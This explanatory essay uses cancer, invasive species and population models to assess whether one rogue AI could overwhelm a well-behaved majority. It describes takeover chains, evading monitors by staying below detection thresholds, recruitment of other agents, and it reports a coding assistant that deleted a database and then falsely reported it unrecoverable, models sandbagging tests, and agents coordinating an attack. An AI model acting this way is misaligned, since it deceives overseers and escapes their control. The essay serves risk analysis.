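# Cancer, invasive species and lone attackers as analogies for one rogue AI among many

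## What does it mean to say that one rogue AI is enough?

An AI system is misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of the people who build or use it. Some researchers argue that a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe even if nearly all other AI systems behaved well. Others answer that the well-behaved majority would contain it. Similar disagreements arose earlier in biology and in the study of institutions. A cell in a body can ignore the limits on its growth, a worker bee can lay her own eggs, and a trader can hide his losses from his bank.

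A *defector* is a unit that gains, or pursues its own ends, by breaking the rules that the system around it depends on. The word implies no intention, so a cell can be a defector. The body, the hive and the bank are *cooperative systems*, which work only while their units keep to shared rules. An introduced species, such as a rat that reaches an island by ship, is a defector in a looser sense, since it comes from outside and never kept the island's rules. *Containment* means keeping a defector and its descendants too few or too weak to destroy the system, even if some survive. *Takeover* means that they destroy, replace or control the system.

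### Models, weights, instances and agents

An AI *model* is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, in which layers of simple processing units pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths. The *weights* are the numbers that record those strengths. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. The finished product is a file of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file afterwards costs almost nothing.

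A company can load the same model weights onto thousands of machines at once, and each running copy is called an *instance*. Instances with identical weights can still behave differently, because each works from its own instructions, documents and conversation. But they share whatever training left in the weights, including the flaws, so many of them may fail together from one cause, which is called a *correlated failure*.

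An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes an international standard that defines an agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment" and acts in pursuit of its goals. Developers usually make one by adding software that lets a model plan, run code, browse the web or use other tools. Some agents start other agents. Kimi K2.5, a model released in early 2026, can direct up to 100 of them.

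All this makes it hard to say what counts as "one AI". Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the home internet connection, consults another company's model, and works alongside a cluster of cheap agents that probe the nearby access points. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or as eighteen.

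They answer that we should count AIs by their goals. Suppose two identical twins care only that one of them gets what she wants, no matter which. Punishing either twin achieves little, because the other carries on for both. Punishing the guilty twin works if each cares only about herself. Similarly, if all the instances of a model pursue a common goal, the rest can continue when one is switched off. If each instance pursues only the task that its own user set, the others have no stake in a defector's success.

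*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, distinguishes one person's instance going rogue from every copy of a model going rogue at the same time. If every copy of a widely used model went rogue at once, the well-behaved AIs might no longer be the majority. The claim that *one* is enough is about a single instance, together with the copies it makes and the existing units it wins over. Winning over existing units, or *recruitment*, differs from copying because it also takes units away from the defence.

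### What counts as rogue

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called an AI system "potentially rogue" if it was autonomous and might act in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". He was writing in 2023, when chatbots had just become widespread but capable agents had not, and he added that no AI system that dangerous existed at the time.

His 2023 definition depends on what a system could do, so any system that meets it is capable of catastrophe by definition. That suits a discussion of which systems nobody should build, but it makes the definition awkward for deciding whether one rogue AI is enough. People have since used "rogue" more loosely. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* applies it to present-day agents that misread a command or "snap", and that people can still unplug. Arbel and colleagues cite a real case of roughly this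 kind from 2025, in which a coding assistant deleted a company's production database during an explicit freeze on changes, then falsely reported that the data was unrecoverable. The assistant broke the rules of the system around it, so we can call it a "defector" without assuming that it could go on to harm a large part of humanity, as the 2023 definition would require.

### The claim as a chain

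For one defector to be enough, five things have to happen.

1. A defector arises. Training may leave an instance with a harmful tendency, or a person may give it a harmful goal.
2. It escapes its local checks, meaning the monitors, limited permissions and human reviewers around that particular instance.
3. It gains resources or numbers: money, computing power, access to other systems, copies or recruits.
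4. It outpaces the response, so that defenders cannot find and undo its gains as fast as it makes them.
5. It does irreversible harm.

The coding assistant got through the second link because nothing stopped the deletion in time. But the chain ended there, because deleting a database gives an AI system no money, computers or copies of itself.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, lay out a similar sequence and insist that each link in it needs its own argument. Evidence that AI systems sometimes deceive their overseers supports the second link but not the fifth. They are especially strict about the end of the sequence. Human populations live far apart and in different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster does not imply extinction. Anyone who predicts an irreversible outcome has to explain why survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Besides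 extinction, the irreversible outcomes they list are an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen even while people remained alive and prosperous.

A little arithmetic shows how lopsided the burden is. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a defector arises, and let each later *p* be the probability of passing that link given that the defector has passed all the earlier ones. The probability of the whole chain is

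*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If any one of the five is zero, *P* is zero, so a single broken link is enough to prevent takeover. If each link has a 50% chance of holding, the whole chain holds about 3% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, it holds about 59% of the time. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

The risk may be higher than this suggests, for two reasons. First, the probabilities are conditional. An agent that has got past its monitors by deceiving them has shown an ability that would also help it against the wider response, so *p*₄ for that agent may be well above the average for all agents. Second, a single flaw may weaken several barriers at once. If the AI system that monitors an agent has the same weights as the agent, one fault in training could both make the agent defect and stop the monitor from detecting it. Sienicki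 and Sienicki make the general point that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, but other routes and shared weaknesses remain.

The other complication is that there may be many attempts. If *n* defectors make independent attempts, each with probability *P* of completing the chain, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. If *P* is one in a thousand, a single attempt almost certainly fails, but a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. This is a version of what *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post of July 2025, calls the "many-to-one" problem of defence. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If one sound safeguard stops every attempt for the same reason, more attempts don't raise the chance of success.

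So "one is enough" can mean at least three things: that one defector could complete the chain, that a given defector probably would, or that one of very many eventually will. Someone can consistently accept the third and reject the second. Much of the disagreement seems to come from people not saying which they mean.

A rogue AI's starting position also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It lists three conditions for this: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. An agent that runs on a cloud computing platform and has authority to start new machines already meets much of the third condition. A customer-service chatbot with the same weights would first have to gain that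 access and authority.

### Two camps

Bengio argued in 2023 that once a recipe for a rogue AI became generally accessible, one or a few people intent on genocide would be enough to build one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that an AI system too weak to be sure of winning might still attempt a takeover if it expected humans to shut it down otherwise.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the opposite view in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He described a contest of "my good AI against your bad AI". If some AI behaved badly, by design or by accident, he said, "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, much as police and armies deal with people who behave badly.

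*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* takes a position between the two, since it makes the outcome depend on what the rogue AI is up against. It describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the AI visibly went rogue and the players, some of them former officials, shut AI down worldwide but still lost. The shutdown took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers and the players had switched off every system that might have competed with it. The exercise is evidence of what informed people expect, but only weak evidence of what would happen, because the players did not act out the later steps. They agreed at the end of the game that the AI would probably manage them.

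### What an analogy can establish

No AI has yet completed the chain, so both camps argue by analogy. LeCun invokes police and armies, and the other camp compares a rogue AI to a cancer cell.

An analogy can show that an outcome is possible. A body of trillions of cooperating cells can die from the descendants of one cell, so a cooperative majority does not always win. Nor does a single defector, since its neighbours sometimes hold it in check. Estimating how often each result occurs would require counting all the attempts, including the failures that nobody noticed. An analogy can also suggest which variables to measure. If doctors find that tumours caught early rarely kill, the time to detection is worth measuring in other systems too.

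A conclusion about one system carries over to another only if the second system has the features that caused the outcome in the first, and nothing else that cancels their effect. Surface resemblance, such as the shared name "virus", does not justify applying conclusions about biological viruses to a computer program, but whether the program copies itself matters a great deal.

Cells and AI instances can both copy themselves. A cell divides in two, and an AI system could, as Bengio noted, replicate itself on any number of computers it can access. Conclusions that depend only on copying may therefore apply to both, such as that a defector is easiest to remove before it has copied itself. The match is only partial, because a cell builds its copy from the nutrients around it, whereas an AI instance needs the weights and a computer powerful enough to run them. A defender who controls either can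 stop the copying. But AI copies would also have an advantage over cells, because they could pool what each has learned.

Unlike an AI agent, a cancer cell has no foresight. A line of cells changes through what Bengio, writing of evolution in general, called "small, more or less random changes", and selection keeps whatever helps at the moment. No cell gives up growth today to be safer next month, but an AI agent might. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. That is a crude case of accepting a worse result now to avoid a constraint later. If a body is safe from most defectors because a cell must stumble on several rare changes in turn, that protection would not carry over to an agent that could work out the whole sequence in advance. Foresight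 also helps defenders, because engineers can repair a weakness before anything has exploited it, and no immune system can plan in that way.

### Replication speed, detectability and defender coordination

Three features bear on the middle of the chain in bodies, colonies, ecosystems, institutions and computer networks alike.

*Replication speed* is how fast a defector adds working units, by copying or recruitment. It matters mainly relative to the speed of the response. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this comparison as a gap between what AI systems can do and what the people and institutions around them can control. They caution that a widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have had spare margin, and that a constant gap may have been too wide from the start.

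*Detectability* is how likely defenders are to notice a defector, and how soon. The effect of a delay depends on how fast the defector grows. One that starts as one unit and stays hidden for ten days will have grown to 1,024 units when the response begins if it doubles every day, but to about three if it doubles every week. Halving the delay therefore helps far more against the faster one. Detection is difficult for AI because a model may behave differently when it is observed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces written reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 model, during an evaluation, raised the possibility that it was being tested.

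*Defender coordination* is the ability of the other units to share what they know and act on it together and in time. Members of a system are *policing* it when they remove defectors or cancel their gains. LeCun takes coordination for granted in his comparison. Police forces and armies have training, radios and a chain of command, whereas a thousand well-behaved AI instances, each busy with its own user's request, have none of these unless someone provides them. Their good behaviour keeps them from joining the attack but isn't enough to make them a defence. Giving all the defenders the same weights might make them easier to coordinate, but it would also expose them to correlated failure if the defector finds a weakness they share.

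## When does a single defector spread, and when does it die out?

Even a defector that copies itself faster than everything around it can die out, because a run of bad luck can remove all its copies while there are still few of them. Victorian mathematicians studied this problem to explain why family names disappear. Their methods work for any *lineage* (a founder and all its descendants), whether of cells, rats or copies of a program.

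### Survival from a single founder

In a *birth and death process*, each unit makes copies at an average rate *b* and disappears at an average rate *d*, independently of the others. Suppose each copy of a rogue program makes an average of 1.05 new copies a day and runs for an average of one day before someone switches it off. Then *b* = 1.05 and *d* = 1, and the number of copies grows by about 5% a day on average.

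Let *q* be the probability that the lineage of one founder eventually dies out. The first thing that happens to the founder is either removal, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or copying, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). Copying leaves two units, and both of their lineages must then die out, which has probability *q*². So

*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + [*b*/(*b* + *d*)] × *q*².

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*. Dawson (2017) explains in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* that the smaller one is the probability of extinction. If *b* is greater than *d*, the lineage survives with probability 1 − *d*/*b*. Otherwise it is certain to die out. The rogue program's chance of survival is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%.

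The average size of the lineage is misleading because most lineages die out. After *t* days the average is *e* to the power (*b* − *d*)*t*, where *e* is about 2.718, so after 100 days it is about 148 copies. By then, 95 lineages out of 100 have died out, and the other five have about 3,100 copies on average. Most that die out do so early. By Dawson's formulas, 89% of all lineages are gone within ten days.

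A lineage with *z* founders dies out only if every founder's line does. *Single-cell mutational burden distributions in birth-death processes* (2023) gives the probability of this as (*d*/*b*)ᶻ, where *b* is the birth rate and *d* is the death rate. If copies appear about 5% faster than they are removed, ten copies have a 39% chance of lasting and a hundred have a 99% chance. A defence that removes copies almost as fast as they appear will therefore usually stop a lone founder but almost never stop a hundred.

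But luck protects a system only against defectors with a slim advantage. If each copy started ten others on average before anyone switched it off, a single defector's line would survive 90% of the time.

### Repeated introductions

The earlier formula for many independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also covers repeated introductions. If a defence stops about 19 in 20 introductions, so that each succeeds with probability *p* = 4.8%, the chance that at least one of *n* = 60 succeeds is about 95%.

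In this model, sixty founders that arrive together do exactly as well as sixty that arrive one at a time. Real founders may get in each other's way. *Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia*, an experimental study of ragweed, allows for this with the formula

*Y* = 1 − (1 − *PN*ᴰ)ᴺ,

where *Y* is the chance that at least one seed establishes itself, *P* is the chance for a seed on its own, *N* is the number that arrive together, and *D* measures crowding, from 0 (none) to −1 (severe). With *P* = 4.8% and *N* = 60, *Y* is 95% when *D* is 0, 31% when *D* is −0.5, and under 5% when *D* is −1. Spreading arrivals out in time avoids the crowding. For introduced species, *Parsing propagule pressure* reports that models favour several small introductions over one large one, with mixed support from experiments.

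If all sixty attempts either succeed or fail together, as attempts by copies of one AI model might, the chance of a success stays at 4.8%. For a real set of attempts, the chance presumably lies between that and 95%. The calculation also assumes that nobody fixes the weakness after the first near miss.

### Taking over a population of fixed size

A birth and death process lets the population grow without limit, but in many systems a defector can spread only by displacing others. The standard model of this is the *Moran process*, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. The population always has *N* units. At each step one unit makes a copy of itself, which replaces a unit picked at random. Units with higher *fitness* are more likely to be copied. Let *r* be a defector's fitness divided by a non-defector's, so that *r* = 1.1 means a 10% advantage. Eventually the defectors either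 die out or make up the whole population. Biologists call the second outcome *fixation*.

Whenever the number of defectors changes, a fall is 1/*r* times as likely as a rise. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, a review of work on cancer, gives a general formula for the fixation probability of one mutant. With a constant ratio of 1/*r* it becomes

ρ = 1/(1 + 1/*r* + 1/*r*² + … + 1/*r*ᴺ⁻¹) = (1 − 1/*r*)/(1 − 1/*r*ᴺ),

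where ρ is the probability that a single defector's descendants replace the whole population. When *r* = 1, all *N* terms in the first form equal 1, so ρ is simply 1/*N*.

| Population size *N* | 10% advantage (*r* = 1.1) | No difference (*r* = 1) | 10% disadvantage (*r* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 9% | 1% | 3 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 9% | 1 in a million | effectively zero |

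A defector with a 10% fitness advantage has about a 9% chance of taking over a population of a hundred, and about the same chance in a population of a million. *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) notes that in large populations this chance tends to 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is the defector's fitness relative to the others. This is the birth and death result with *r* in place of *b*/*d*. A larger population is also likely to produce more defectors. If one new unit in every 10,000 is a defector, a population of a million produces about 100 defectors per generation, while a population of a hundred produces about one every 100 generations.

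To contain a defector, a well-behaved majority has to push *r* below 1, for example by policing. Being a majority is not enough. LeCun's claim that good AIs would take down a bad one means that they would do this reliably. If he is right, large numbers help a lot, but small groups are still exposed, because a defector with a 10% disadvantage takes over a group of ten about 6% of the time. *Fixation probabilities on superstars, revisited and revised* (2013) notes that an advantageous mutant has "no guarantee" of fixation and that an inferior one is not certain to disappear.

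The Moran process also assumes that any unit can replace any other. When units can replace only their neighbours in a network, an advantageous defector's chance of taking over is higher than 1 − 1/*r* on some networks.

### A shrinking lineage with constant arrivals

Suppose defenders do well enough that every defector lineage shrinks. Each unit leaves *m* successors on average, with *m* below 1, and *F* new defectors arrive in every generation. In an AI system the arrivals might come from flaws in training, or from people who keep giving agents harmful goals. If there are *M* defectors now, the next generation will have *mM* successors plus *F* arrivals. The average stops changing when *M* = *mM* + *F*, which gives

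*M* = *F*/(1 − *m*).

With *F* = 10 and *m* = 0.9, the population settles at an average of 100. Starting from nothing, it has 10 defectors in the first generation, 19 in the second, 27 in the third and 65 in the tenth. Every lineage eventually dies out, after an average of ten defectors including the original arrival. But new lineages replace the old ones, so an inspector who came back every year would find about a hundred defectors each time and might wrongly conclude that the defence was failing. *Moments of the stationary distribution of subcritical multitype Galton-Watson processes with immigration* (2020) states that a shrinking population dies out exponentially fast without arrivals but can settle into a steady distribution with them.

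Halving the arrivals to 5 would halve the standing population to 50, and so would cutting *m* from 0.9 to 0.8. If *m* rose to 0.99, the population would rise to 1,000. Instant removal, with *m* = 0, would still leave 10 new defectors in each generation, because removing lineages doesn't stop new ones from arriving.

Lineages that are dying out are still dangerous if some of their members can change, which is a good reason to keep removing them. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) calculates the chance that a shrinking lineage produces a further mutant before it dies out, and that this mutant's own line then grows. Suppose one new unit in 10,000 is a variant whose line grows, with the 4.8% chance of survival from earlier. A population that makes 100 new units per generation produces such a variant about once in 100 generations, and one whose line survives about once in 2,100. Cutting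 *m* to 0.5 shrinks the population to 20 and increases the wait for a surviving line to about 10,500 generations.

### The race between growth and response

Once a lineage has escaped early bad luck, its growth is fairly regular and timing matters more than chance. One copy becomes about a million after 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Let τ be the doubling time, *D* the number of copies at which defenders notice, and *H* the number at which the harm is done. The time left after detection is

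*T* = τ × log₂(*H*/*D*),

where log₂ counts how many doublings separate the two numbers. If defenders notice at 1,000 copies and the harm comes at a million, about ten doublings remain. That leaves ten hours if the copies double every hour, and 100 minutes if they double every ten minutes.

A team that needs three hours to act would face about 8,000 copies in the slower case. In the faster case, it would act 80 minutes after the copies had passed a million. Detecting the copies at ten instead of 1,000 gives the team between six and seven more doublings, which is more than six hours in the slower case but only about 66 minutes in the faster one. If defenders can't respond faster, they have to slow the doubling, for example by restricting who can start new machines.

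The same arithmetic applies to cleanup. If a response removes 999 of every 1,000 copies from a population of a million, 1,000 remain, and ten doublings bring the population back to about a million.

No growth of this kind continues forever. Dawson describes the *logistic* model, which multiplies the growth rate by 1 − *x*/*K*, where *x* is the current number and *K* is the most the environment can support. If a program's copies can reach two million computers, growth slows by half at a million copies but by only 0.05% at a thousand. A shortage of computers would therefore limit the final size of the outbreak without giving defenders much more time at the start.

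### Defectors whose success depends on their numbers

So far we have treated a defector's advantage as constant, but under *frequency dependence* it changes with the defectors' share of the population. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* examines mutations that give little or no advantage while they are rare, as might be true of an ability to talk when nobody else can. Such a mutation must first spread by luck, so it is much less likely to take over the whole population than one that helps from the start.

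Suppose defectors in a Moran process with *N* = 100 have a 10% fitness disadvantage while there are 20 or fewer of them and a 10% advantage above that. The general formula still applies, with a different ratio at each step. A single defector has a 0.6% chance of taking over, compared with 9% if it had the advantage throughout. The chance rises to 11% with ten initial defectors, 42% with twenty, and 91% with forty.

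If the two conditions are swapped, defectors gain while rare and lose once common. This is the usual position of a freeloader, who needs other people to do the work. A single defector reaches 20 units about 11% of the time, which is higher than before, but it takes over the whole population only about once in 6,100 attempts. The likely result is a long stalemate, with around 20 defectors contained but not eliminated.

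A single defector's chance of taking over depends on the size of the fitness differences as well as on the threshold. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* describes a "one-third rule" from 2004, which applies when those differences are very small. In a large population of constant size, a type that does better when common has more than the neutral chance of 1/*N* if its threshold is below one third. The example above has a threshold of a fifth, but its chance is below the neutral 1% because a 10% disadvantage is too large for the rule to apply. With differences of 0.1%, the chance is just over 1%. The paper also suggests that no similar rule may hold when the population's size fluctuates.

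Defectors can appear to need a minimum number to spread even when each one's chance of success is the same however many there are. In laboratory experiments, microbes with unusually high mutation rates, called mutators, tended to die out when they started rare and take over when they started common. The simulations in *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent* reproduced that pattern even though each mutator had the same chance of taking over, about 0.056%, whatever the mutators' starting share. By the formula for repeated introductions, a hundred mutators then succeed about 5% of the time and ten thousand almost always. Testing for a true threshold requires checking whether the chance per defector rises with their number.

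Experiments with AI agents have found that a minority must reach a certain size to convert a group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired up agents at random and rewarded them for naming the same letter. Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always named another. Below a critical number the group stayed mixed, and above it everyone switched. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the critical share for many pairs of words. In groups built on a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents were enough to shift the group from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of 25%. The critical share for AI populations seems to depend on the group's current convention and the one the minority is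 promoting.

These games reward agreement, which makes tipping more likely. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), stubborn agents mostly prevented agreement and barely moved the group's average opinion. It also matters whether a population that has tipped can tip back. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), the average behaviour of a simulated security team returned towards its original level once the adversaries had gone. But in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents that ran on a Mistral model kept a belief after the pressure to adopt it had stopped. If a population behaves like those agents, removing the original defectors after the belief has spread will not reverse it.

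A threshold does not make a population permanently safe. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) uses a model of AI agents to show that a population can repel every small invasion and still be taken over if a rare run of mutations pushes it past the threshold.

### What the models leave out

The largest omission from all these models is planning, since their defectors copy themselves whenever they can. An AI agent that knew its monitors looked for a thousand copies could stop at 900 and spend the time gaining access to more computers. An agent that would fail while rare could behave well until there were enough others like it. We could then learn little from the 0.6% in the example above, because the defectors would skip the stage at which they usually fail.

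Copies with the same weights might skip that stage without planning to, if one input made them all defect together. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that alignment is harder to sustain when instances all act alike than when they choose independently.

The copying models also leave out recruitment. If 40 defectors face 60 well-behaved agents, making ten copies changes the balance to 50 to 60, while recruiting ten of those agents changes it to 50 to 50. Recruitment also needs no new computers or access to the weights. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, suggests that recruitment has already happened among AI agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack through unintended channels and, in their written reasoning, cited their peers as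 grounds for continuing.

Models of epidemics come closer to this. The key quantity in the one that Dawson describes is

*R*₀ = β*S*/γ,

where *S* is the number of agents still open to recruitment, β is the rate at which one defector wins over any one of them, and γ is the rate at which defenders remove a defector. With *S* = 1,000, β = 0.0004 a day and γ = 0.2 a day, *R*₀ is 2, so each early defector recruits two others before its removal. The number of defectors grows until only 500 agents remain open to recruitment, and then falls. Still, this treats persuasion as a matter of chance contact, like a cough on a train. An agent that can plan would choose whom to approach, and might well begin with the monitors.

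## How does one cell become a lethal cancer, and what usually stops it?

The trillions of cells in a human body all descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same DNA, but that doesn't guarantee they will cooperate. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, argues that every large cooperative system needs several overlapping checks on cheating, even if its units are genetically identical. Cancer develops when enough of those checks fail in the descendants of one cell.

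### Five rules that cancer cells break

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) defines cheating as breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cheater an advantage over other cells. "Cheating", like "defector", doesn't imply that the cell has a strategy. The paper identifies five kinds of cooperation that a body depends on, which it calls the *five foundations of multicellularity*.

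| Foundation | Healthy cells | Cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on growth | Most divide rarely or never | Keep dividing |
| Controlled cell death | Self-destruct when damaged or no longer needed | Survive when they should die |
| Division of labour | Mature into a type with a particular job | Stay immature and form disorganised masses |
| Sharing of resources | Draw on a common supply of oxygen and nutrients | Make new blood vessels grow towards them and take more than their share |
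| Upkeep of surroundings | Maintain the protein scaffolding between cells | Break down the scaffolding, which opens a path into nearby tissue |

Strictly speaking, a growth is a cancer only if it has invaded through the membrane beneath its own tissue or spread to distant parts of the body. Aktipis and colleagues looked for a broader category, cancer-like growths, in animals, plants, fungi and algae, and found failures in the division of labour among cells in every form of multicellular life. So a cell that stops doing its job may be the most general sign of cancer.

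### From one cell to a spreading tumour

Cancer starts with a mutation, a change in a cell's DNA caused by damage or a copying error. Most mutations don't change how the cell behaves. Occasionally one gives the cell an advantage over its neighbours, and that cell's descendants, called a *clone*, spread through a patch of tissue.

One mutation is rarely enough for cancer, because other safeguards still work. But a growing clone makes the next mutation more likely. If a particular second mutation occurs in one cell in a million, a lone cell will almost certainly not have it, but there is a 63% chance that at least one cell in a clone of a million does. That cell can start a faster-growing clone inside the first, and the process repeats. Eventually a descendant may break through the membrane, travel through the blood and start new tumours elsewhere. Doctors call this last step *metastasis*.

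### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

In *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018) measured how far this process goes in people without cancer. They took the lining of the oesophagus from nine deceased organ donors aged 20 to 75, none with a known oesophageal disease, and cut it into 844 samples of two square millimetres each. The tissue looked normal under the microscope. They sequenced 74 cancer-related genes, reading each stretch of DNA about 870 times to catch mutations that only a few cells carried.

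The researchers compared mutations that change a protein with those that don't, to find out which had helped their clones grow. Mutations that leave the protein unchanged should rarely affect growth, so if protein-changing mutations are unusually common in clones large enough to detect, they probably helped those clones expand. Fourteen genes showed this pattern, and at least eleven of them are known to drive oesophageal cancer. The researchers estimated that about 17 square centimetres of normal tissue contained some 3,900 mutations that had given cells an advantage. Sequencing more than a thousand cancers had yielded a similar number.

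In the middle-aged and elderly donors, 12% to 80% of cells had mutations in a gene called NOTCH1, and 2% to 37% had mutations in TP53, which normally helps stop damaged cells from dividing. In the three donors under 40, only 1% to 6% of cells had NOTCH1 mutations. Some clones had already gained a second mutation. One clone in the oldest donor began with a cell that had a TP53 mutation, and three separate branches of it had each gained another.

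Nine donors are too few to give reliable rates for the whole population, but the general picture fits other evidence. Ducasse, Arnal and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer*, conclude that the body can't prevent tumours from starting but usually stops them from becoming malignant. Most people have precancerous growths or small contained tumours somewhere, such as the prostate, thyroid or breast.

A mutant cell therefore almost never becomes a lethal cancer, but people have so many mutant cells that cancer causes about one in six deaths worldwide. Cancer is a real case in which a typical defector isn't enough to cause disaster, but a large population of defectors often includes one that is.

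### How neighbouring cells remove early tumours

NOTCH1 mutations are the most common in the normal oesophagus, but not the most dangerous. Only about 10% of oesophageal cancers of the relevant type have them, a smaller share than in much of the surrounding healthy tissue, while over 90% have TP53 mutations. Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023), in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, found that NOTCH1 mutations help clones spread through normal tissue but impair tumour growth. King, Abbie and colleagues found that TP53 mutants had less of an advantage in human tissue already full of NOTCH1 mutants, so less dangerous mutant cells can apparently hinder more dangerous ones.

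In *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours* (2021), Colom, Herms and colleagues tested this kind of competition in mice. Most microscopic tumours in the oesophagus soon disappeared because mutant clones in the surrounding tissue displaced them. The researchers found no sign of extra cell death, slower division or an immune attack. More tumours disappeared when they added highly competitive clones, and fewer did when they used a drug to block the competition. According to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Mutated cells drive out early tumours from the oesophagus* (2021), these tumours contained up to about 100 cells, and researchers still need to check whether the same thing happens in people.

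According to *Tumor initiation and early tumorigenesis*, ordinary cells in the mouse pancreas and intestine can also squeeze out living neighbours that have a mutation in Ras, another cancer gene. But some mutations turn cells into "supercompetitors", which eliminate the normal cells around them.

Displacement works without an alarm or central coordination because space is scarce and the neighbours are strong enough to hold it. Ducasse and colleagues argue that cheats of all kinds do best in disturbed places with spare resources. For AI, the nearest equivalent of spare space might be idle computers that nobody is watching. However, well-behaved AI instances don't automatically fill idle computers, so people would have to arrange that protection.

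### Immune surveillance and escape

Tumours that survive their neighbours may still meet the immune system. Most cells display fragments of their proteins on surface molecules called MHC, and immune cells known as T cells can attack a cell whose fragments look abnormal. Swann and Smyth (2007), in *Immune surveillance of tumors*, divide the encounter into three phases:

- *Elimination*: immune cells destroy the new tumour cells.
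- *Equilibrium*: some tumour cells survive, but the immune system keeps their numbers down, perhaps for years, while they continue to mutate.
- *Escape*: a variant arises that immune cells cannot detect or cannot kill, and the tumour grows.

The evidence for elimination comes largely from mice without a working immune system. In one strain that lacked T cells and antibody-producing B cells, 35% of the animals had intestinal cancer and 15% had lung cancer by 15 or 16 months. Another 50% had benign intestinal tumours. In people, drugs that stop the body rejecting a transplanted organ raise the risk of certain cancers by a factor of 3 to 100. Swann and Smyth warn that viral infections and direct effects of the drugs may explain part of this increase. They also describe mouse tumours on which the immune system had little effect.

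Equilibrium was harder to demonstrate, because a dormant tumour is easy to miss. WashU's *Immune system can drive cancers into dormant state* describes how Robert Schreiber, Mark Smyth and colleagues injected mice with small doses of a carcinogen and set aside those that developed obvious tumours. The rest had only small, stable lumps. When the researchers disabled parts of the immune system in these mice, tumours rapidly appeared in half of them, according to *Different evasion strategies in multiple myeloma*. *Lessons from Cancer Immunoediting in Cutaneous Melanoma* reports that the same treatment had no effect in mice that already lacked T and B cells, which suggests that the immune system had been holding existing tumours in check and that the new growths had not come from cells that had only just turned cancerous.

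A transplant experiment shows how the immune system changes the tumours that survive it. Researchers grew tumours in normal mice and in mice without T and B cells, then transplanted them into other normal mice. *Cancer immunotherapy in progress* recounts that the new hosts rejected 40% of the tumours from the immunodeficient mice but none of those from normal mice. In the original normal mice, the immune system had presumably removed the cells that were easiest to recognise.

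Tumours escape the immune system partly by no longer making the proteins that T cells recognise, or by displaying fewer MHC molecules. They can also carry surface molecules that switch T cells off, or release chemicals that weaken the immune response. Some recruit immune cells that normally restrain other immune cells. Swann and Smyth describe mice that reject a second graft of a tumour while the first continues to grow elsewhere in the body. The immune system can evidently recognise those tumour cells, so recognition alone isn't enough to destroy a tumour that has changed its surroundings.

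### Treatment, resistance and cooperation

Treatment can select for resistant cells in the same way. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, and one in a million happen to be resistant to a drug. The drug kills all the others, leaving a thousand cells, and after 20 doublings there are about a billion again. Repeating the treatment would now achieve very little, because nearly all the cells are resistant.

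*Therapy-induced immunoediting and the evolution of cancer immune escape* (Meng and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem with treatments that stimulate the immune system. These can remove the visible tumour cells and leave behind those best able to avoid attack. The survivors may then stay in equilibrium for a time, and Meng and Wang propose looking for them during that period, for example by testing the blood for tumour DNA.

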